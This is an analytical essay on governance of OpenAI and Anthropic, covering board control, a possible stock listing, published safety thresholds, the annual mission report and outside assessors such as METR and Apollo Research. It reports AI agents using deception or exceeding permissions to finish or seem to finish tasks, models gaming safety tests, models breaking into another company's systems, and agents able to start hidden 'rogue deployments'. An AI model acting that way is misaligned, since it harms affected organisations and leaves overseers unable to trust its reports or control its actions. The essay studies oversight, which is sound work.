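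They were fairly restrained for critics. They declared no commitment broken, and they gave OpenAI the benefit of the doubt on eight that had little public evidence either way. Four of the five commitments they rated as fully met concern easily confirmed facts, such as the location of OpenAI's headquarters and the presence of its Charter on its website. The evidence for the fifth, the committee's power to halt releases, is Kolter's testimony.

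The evidence for the three worst ratings is weaker than the ratings suggest. On the mission-only rule, the critics argue that serious incidents call OpenAI's priorities into question, but directors who cared only about humanity could also have overseen a badly contained test, so the incident is better evidence of poor supervision than of greed. On independence, the critics concede that OpenAI meets a narrow definition, since Altman is the only director who works for the company. On resources, they could report only that they saw no sign of the staff they would expect, because the agreement between the Foundation and the company is secret.

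Christiano's appointment has since settled one of the two open items. The other, the annual report, was due around the anniversary of the restructuring in late October. Bonta's lawsuit has made the safety question more pressing, but the question remains open because the suit so far consists of allegations.

OpenAI says that its discussions with the attorneys general led to several changes that left it and the public better off, and critics largely agree. It also maintains that its structure is "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today". Whether that is true depends on which features are compared. The Foundation's formal rights are stronger than those of Anthropic's trust in some ways, since it appoints the whole board and employees can't overrule it. But none of Anthropic's trustees owns shares in the company, whereas the Foundation's wealth consists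 largely of OpenAI stock.

### What a stock market listing could change

OpenAI's finance chief told employees in August 2026 that the company would be public in 2027 or sooner. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, interprets the July board appointments as preparation for going public.

A listing would not by itself end the Foundation's control, because new ordinary shares would not change the Class N rights. But underwriters or investors might ask OpenAI to simplify its charter first. The Foundation would have to agree to any reduction of its rights, and nine of the eleven people who would make that decision also sit on the board of the company that wants to sell the shares. Nobody has confirmed that the committee's contract with the company would remain in force after a listing.

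The company's other shareholders already have one power over its directors that gets little attention. According to Not For Private Gain's 2025 statement, a two-thirds vote of the shareholders can remove a director, although the other shareholders can't remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. With nine directors, that means three a year. The Foundation is the largest obstacle to such a vote, and it becomes a smaller one each time OpenAI issues shares. If each share has one vote and the Foundation opposes a removal, the others need the following majority among themselves:

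| Foundation's stake | Share of the other votes needed to remove a director |
|---|---|
| 26% | 90% |
| 22% | 85% |
| 15% | 78% |

These requirements are hard to meet, and the Foundation would choose the replacements, so investors could not install directors of their own. But they could still remove a director as a warning to others. A director who voted for a costly delay would risk losing the seat, while one who voted for the release would run that risk only if the Foundation objected.

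As at Anthropic, a stock market listing would also make it much cheaper for shareholders to sue over how the directors balance profit and purpose. On safety questions, the mission-only rule gives OpenAI's directors a good answer to investors who want more profit, so the directors have a reason to define safety broadly.

Because the Foundation appoints all of OpenAI's directors, stock exchanges would probably treat OpenAI as a controlled company and not require a majority of its directors to be independent. OpenAI's promise to the attorneys general to have such a majority would remain in force, and the company's own board would still judge who is independent.

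Investors would at least learn more than the public knows now. Anthropic revealed the employees' check on its trust only when it filed a prospectus. OpenAI would have to describe the Foundation's rights, the directors' business interests and the membership of the board's committees in its own prospectus, and could be sued for errors. Critics might then be able to replace several of their "presumed" ratings with real ones.

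## Open goal-setting: what a mission-driven board can publish and be judged by

In a prospectus, a company has to describe who controls it, but not what its board is trying to achieve for humanity or how anybody could tell that it had failed. A mission-driven board could publish that itself. The argument that it should has four premises:

1. No share price measures how well such a board is doing, and the people it exists to serve have no vote.
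2. Outsiders can therefore judge the board only against goals it has declared.
3. Goals conflict, so outsiders also need to know which one gives way.
4. Without published results, outsiders can't compare what the board did with what it promised.

If all this is right, the board should publish its goals, how it ranks them and its results.

### Why declared goals matter, and why boards avoid ranking them

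Outsiders can judge some of a board's conduct without knowing its declared goals. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, doesn't need OpenAI's mission statement to argue that the company became a public nuisance when its AI models broke into another company's systems. But this works only for conduct that almost anyone would consider bad. Most of a board's choices are between defensible options, such as releasing a medical model now or spending six months fixing it. Outsiders can't call either choice a failure unless they know what the board was trying to do.

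Outsiders can't tell from a mission statement alone how a company ranks its goals when they conflict. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, quotes Google DeepMind's mission, "to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity". This is very close to the public benefit in Anthropic's charter, although DeepMind belongs to a conventional company. She argues that all the leading developers eventually settle conflicts in favour of money, whatever their legal structure. If she is right, an honest ranking would put revenue first, and a mission-driven board is unlikely to publish that. It might publish a more flattering ranking and ignore it, so outsiders also need to see the results.

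Boards also have a legal reason to stay vague. Bonta calls OpenAI's safety promises deceptive, which he could not do if OpenAI had made none. Lawsuits like his give declared goals some force, but they also encourage a company's lawyers to cut anything precise.

A strict ranking can also be unwise. If safety always came before access, a board would have to withhold a model that could save thousands of lives in order to remove a one-in-a-billion risk. A better rule is to give safety priority only when the risk exceeds a stated level, and otherwise let the board weigh other considerations too.

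### Does publication help if readers cannot remove anyone?

The argument also assumes that publishing goals changes what directors do, even when readers have no power to remove them. Evidence from hospitals gives some reason to doubt this. Medicare has published American hospitals' death and readmission rates for years, yet Lewellen and colleagues found that nonprofit hospital boards did not tie chief executives' pay to those rates.

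But some readers have powers other than a vote. Attorneys general can sue, engineers can leave, and the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's trustees can replace company directors. The foundation and the trustees could more easily defend replacing a director who had broken a published rule. If OpenAI had published a standard for what its chief executive must tell the board, employees could have checked Sam Altman's 2023 dismissal against it, though they would still have had a financial interest in reversing the dismissal.

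Anthropic's conduct in autumn 2026 is better evidence that publication can matter. Its safety policy includes a threshold for how much AI speeds up AI research. In August it said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company added in a private version of the same report that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

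METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, read the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

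Because the threshold was public, METR could dispute a specific claim and Anthropic could concede the point, without anyone having to remove a director. But Anthropic was about to sell shares, and investors can sue over misleading statements in a securities filing, so securities law may have prompted the concession as much as METR did.

### Five things to publish

| What a board can publish | What outsiders can check with it | OpenAI, late 2026 | Anthropic, late 2026 |
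|---|---|---|---|
| Its reading of the mission | Which goals count, and which gives way | Five principles | Five "pillars" |
| Thresholds set in advance | Whether it kept to a limit it chose before it knew the cost | Preparedness Framework | Thresholds in its safety policy |
| Who decides | Whom to hold responsible | Main roles public, the safety committee's contract secret | Much clearer since the prospectus |
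| A record of decisions | Whether it used its powers | Two formal delays, known from court testimony | Risk reports, partly redacted |
| Outside assessment | Whether its own account is accurate | Pilots with four organisations | Reviews by METR |

The thresholds probably matter most. A board that decides how much risk is acceptable after seeing a model's sales forecast will be tempted to choose a level the model meets. A record of decisions also means little without thresholds, because nobody can tell whether a committee such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee should have asked for no delays or for five.

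### Turning "all of humanity" into one commitment

For the invented model that diagnoses illness well but occasionally helps a novice make a dangerous virus, a board could turn "benefits all of humanity" into the following commitment. The figures are also invented.

| Part | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Reading of the mission | A model that could help start an epidemic does not benefit all of humanity, so this limit comes before access and revenue |
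| Indicator | How much more often novices complete a harmless stand-in task with the model than with only a search engine |
| Threshold | The top of the 95% confidence interval for that difference must stay below 10 percentage points |
| Who decides | The Safety and Security Committee; the company may not release the model until it votes |
| Outside assessment | Testers whom the committee chooses run the trial |
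| Reporting date | The committee publishes the result and its decision within 30 days, and a summary every 31 October |

Suppose 200 novices try the task with the model and 200 without it. Without it, 20 succeed (10%), and with it 28 do (14%). The model seems to add only 4 points, but in a trial this small the true effect could be much larger. The margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 200 + 0.14 × 0.86 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.064

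or 6.4 points. The interval therefore reaches up to 10.4 points, and the model fails. If the testers had recruited 400 people for each group and found the same percentages, the margin would have been 4.5 points and the model would have passed at 8.5.

Applying the limit to the top of the interval gives the company a reason to pay for a larger trial. If the board had applied it to the 4-point estimate, the company could have passed with a small trial that happened to come out well.

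Critics could still think 10 points is far too lax, but they would have a number to dispute before the release. The commitment also covers only one danger. It doesn't settle what the board owes a translator who loses her work, and a board would need quite a few such commitments to cover even the main risks.

### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework comes closest to this kind of commitment. In it, OpenAI commits to halting further development of any model that reaches "critical" ability in biology and chemistry, hacking or AI research. But when OpenAI rated Astra critical for hacking, it had not prepared a response to a model crossing that threshold. After a partial pause, it restarted its largest training run on 28 August 2026. Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI improvised Astra's safeguards when it should have taken them from an existing standard.

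In May 2026 OpenAI published a narrower document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California's AI safety law, SB 53, and the European Union's code of practice. If OpenAI violates this one, it faces penalties under SB 53.

| | Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| A model reaches critical ability | OpenAI stops further development | No such commitment |
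| Outside testing | OpenAI works with third parties | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covered | Largely not covered |

Not For Private Gain argues that the new document casts serious doubt on OpenAI's commitment to the old one. A more innocent explanation is that a company's lawyers put only what the law requires into a binding document. Either way, OpenAI risks fewer penalties for breaking its stricter promises than for breaking its weaker ones. A law that punishes developers for breaking their own rules encourages them to write weak rules, unless it also sets a minimum standard.

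### The annual mission report

OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general require the company to publish an annual report on its progress towards the mission. The first was due around the end of October 2026 and seems not to have appeared by early December. In September, Not For Private Gain listed eight topics the report should cover.

| Topic | Kind of disclosure |
|---|---|
| What counts as a "safety and security" decision | Who decides |
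| When and how the safety committee used its powers | Record of decisions |
| The committee's money, staff and access to technology | Who decides |
| How the committee learned of safety incidents | Record of decisions |
| How directors on both boards handle divided loyalties | Record of decisions |
| Whether OpenAI would still stop competing and help a rival that was close to AGI | Reading of the mission |
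| Whether a stock market listing would weaken the Foundation's control | Who decides |
| Which directors are independent, and by what standard | Who decides |

Among other things, the coalition wants figures for the committee's resources, so that people can track them from year to year, and asks whether the committee had any say in OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. OpenAI could answer most of these requests without revealing how it builds its models.

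But seven of the eight topics concern who holds power and how they have used it. OpenAI could cover the whole list without giving any evidence that its technology benefits humanity. That is not a flaw in the list, because the coalition chose topics that bear on the Foundation's control. The public would also need facts about results.

Delaware's statute does not require a public report, but in its *2026 Public Benefit Report*, Anthropic promises to publish one every year on how it defines success and what progress it has made. The report divides the company's mission into five pillars. The first is "The technical problems of AI safety are solved", and the fifth is that everyone shares AI's benefits. The report ends with a commentary from the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

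The pillars make Anthropic's mission more concrete than the sentence in its charter. But the online summary in Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* includes no rule for choosing between them. Under the third pillar, democracies should "hold the lead in AI", which could conflict with the first if keeping the lead meant testing less. Results are also hard to interpret without targets. In the foreword, Anthropic writes that people defending computer systems used its model Claude to find more than 33,000 serious security flaws, but nobody had announced beforehand how many would count as success, and an attacker could use the same ability.

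### What outside assessors may see and publish

Outside assessors can check a board's account of its own success, but so far the companies have set the terms.

METR's two main reviews of Anthropic in autumn 2026 show how much those terms vary. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal risk report. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), staff worked inside the company for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The table compares both with a pilot that Apollo Research, another testing organisation, began at OpenAI in November.

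| | METR at Anthropic, October | METR at Anthropic, November | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Internal risk report | Staff and internal data, eleven weeks | Selected models, data and staff, four months |
| Company's power over the text | Could veto it or redact any part | Could redact non-public information | May ask to redact confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
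| Assessor's protection | Published a statement on redactions | Could disclose redactions and whether findings depended on them | May explain how redactions affect its conclusions |
| Outcome | No redactions | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative | Two reports to come |

Anthropic removed nothing from the review it could have vetoed, but a great deal from the one where METR had better access. Assessors who see more confidential information have more to leave out, so greater access may give the public a better-informed verdict but less of the evidence behind it.

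In October, METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk from misaligned models low, mainly because the models had limited abilities. But Jurkovic and colleagues called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They had also read examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, and these led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. So the published text gave too favourable a picture of at least the monitoring, and readers learned this only because someone outside the company had seen both versions.

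*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. METR also acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI companies' employees, and it shares a building with some of them. An auditor with such ties would probably have to step aside. Gyges made the charge of dependence in September, and it is weaker now because METR took no payment for the November assessment and publicly disagreed with Anthropic on an important point. But Anthropic's power to end the arrangement is a serious weakness, because the company is most likely to use it when a review would matter most.

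OpenAI's assessors work under tighter limits. In September Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that none of them can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. Apollo can talk to employees without OpenAI present only if OpenAI has approved them in advance. OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

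The limits on conversations matter because staff often notice trouble before it reaches an official record. After the Hugging Face attack, one OpenAI employee said that "related incidents have been happening for a while". Under its terms, Apollo couldn't publish a remark like that unless OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established the fact independently. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could disclose the refusal.

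The four arrangements also differ more than their shared label suggests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. He welcomes the programme but thinks it falls well short of what Altman promised.

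In a broader review for its first Frontier Risk Report, in spring 2026, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded, according to its *Progress Report* (2026), that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment" (agents running without human knowledge or permission) but could not hide a large one from an active investigation. METR thinks regular reviews of a whole company are more promising than reviews of one model at its release. A regular review would also cover prototypes that a company never means to sell, such as one involved in the Hugging Face attack, and a board could time it to fit its annual report.

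### Auditors before standards

Outside checks may soon become routine. In September 2026, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. OpenAI says its pilots are part of how it is meeting its commitments under the accord.

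So the companies have to hire auditors a month before the standards are due. The order may do little harm, since a new auditor needs a few weeks to learn how a company works. But it illustrates a worry that the METR researcher Ajeya Cotra had already raised in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Cotra argues that plans to audit AI companies are premature because the companies' safety claims are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. An accountant can check a company's profit because accounting standards define profit, but nobody has defined an acceptable risk of losing control of an AI system.

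Cotra wants outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can. If they published only a verdict, the public would have to trust another closed organisation. Publishing the evidence would also let other developers copy methods that work and let scientists outside the industry help set the standards. Those scientists could also judge the investigators, which would make it harder for a company to hire a friendly one.

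### Gaming, secrecy and convenient changes

Published targets would worsen the multitask problem that Holmstrom and Milgrom described, in which rewarding measured work draws effort away from work that is harder to measure. AI adds an unusual difficulty because the model itself can game the test. METR found that AI agents given hard tasks routinely used deception or exceeded their permissions to finish the task or appear to have finished it. Cotra adds that outsiders can hardly tell whether training has made a model safer or only taught it to score well on safety tests.

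In the virus example, the company could train its model to refuse the stand-in task and leave the real danger in place. This is much harder if outside testers choose the task after training ends. The board can publish what it tests for and the results while keeping the questions secret, as examiners do. Paying anyone a bonus when a model passes would also be unwise.

The need for secrecy is a stronger objection to publishing. Anthropic said its November redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This counts as a safety reason because its chief executive has called on the industry to slow down, but a company protecting its lead would give the same reason. OpenAI wants time to fix the problems assessors find before the assessors publish them, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. Such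 delays are common in computer security, where early publication can help attackers.

But these reasons justify hiding methods and unfixed flaws much better than they justify hiding decisions. If OpenAI's committee delayed a model for six weeks because the safeguards failed a test, it could say so, and competitors would learn very little.

Published goals also go out of date. OpenAI promised to review the Preparedness Framework at least once a year, but by September 2026 the framework had gone 17 months without an update. A limit written for one generation of models may be useless for the next, so a board has to be able to change it, but this also lets the board loosen a limit just before it would apply. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists an updated threshold for automated AI research, the subject on which METR disputed the company's conclusions.

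Publication lets people see such changes, though it doesn't prevent them. Fortune (2026) could trace the changes in OpenAI's mission statement because charities' tax returns are public. Anthropic listed its changes near the front of its report. A board could go further and apply looser limits only to models whose training starts after the change, while applying stricter limits immediately. It could still make an exception in an emergency, but it would have to publish and explain it.

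### Partial remedies

| Remedy | What it achieves | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential reports to a regulator | Somebody with legal powers sees the evidence | The public can't tell whether the regulator understood it or acted |
| A published list of redactions | Readers know how much a verdict rests on hidden evidence | They still can't examine that evidence |
| Publication after a delay | Commercial secrets lose much of their value in the meantime | It comes too late to affect a release |
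| Published reasons for each change | Outsiders can judge whether a new limit is an excuse | A company can give a poor reason and carry on |

California already uses two of these. Under SB 53, large developers must publish a justification within 30 days of making a material change to their safety framework. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, but the public has no right to see these summaries. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, OpenAI asked the governor to strengthen the law after the Hugging Face incident, including by adding independent audits.

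A board can publish its reasons for any decision it has made with little risk beyond embarrassment. Evidence that could help attackers or speed up competitors is better reported confidentially to a regulator. These reports would be more useful if the regulator then stated publicly whether the evidence supported the company's conclusion. That requires a regulator with enough specialists to disagree with the company, which few states have.

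These companies can remove any assessor now working inside them if they dislike the findings, but they couldn't remove a regulator. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors.
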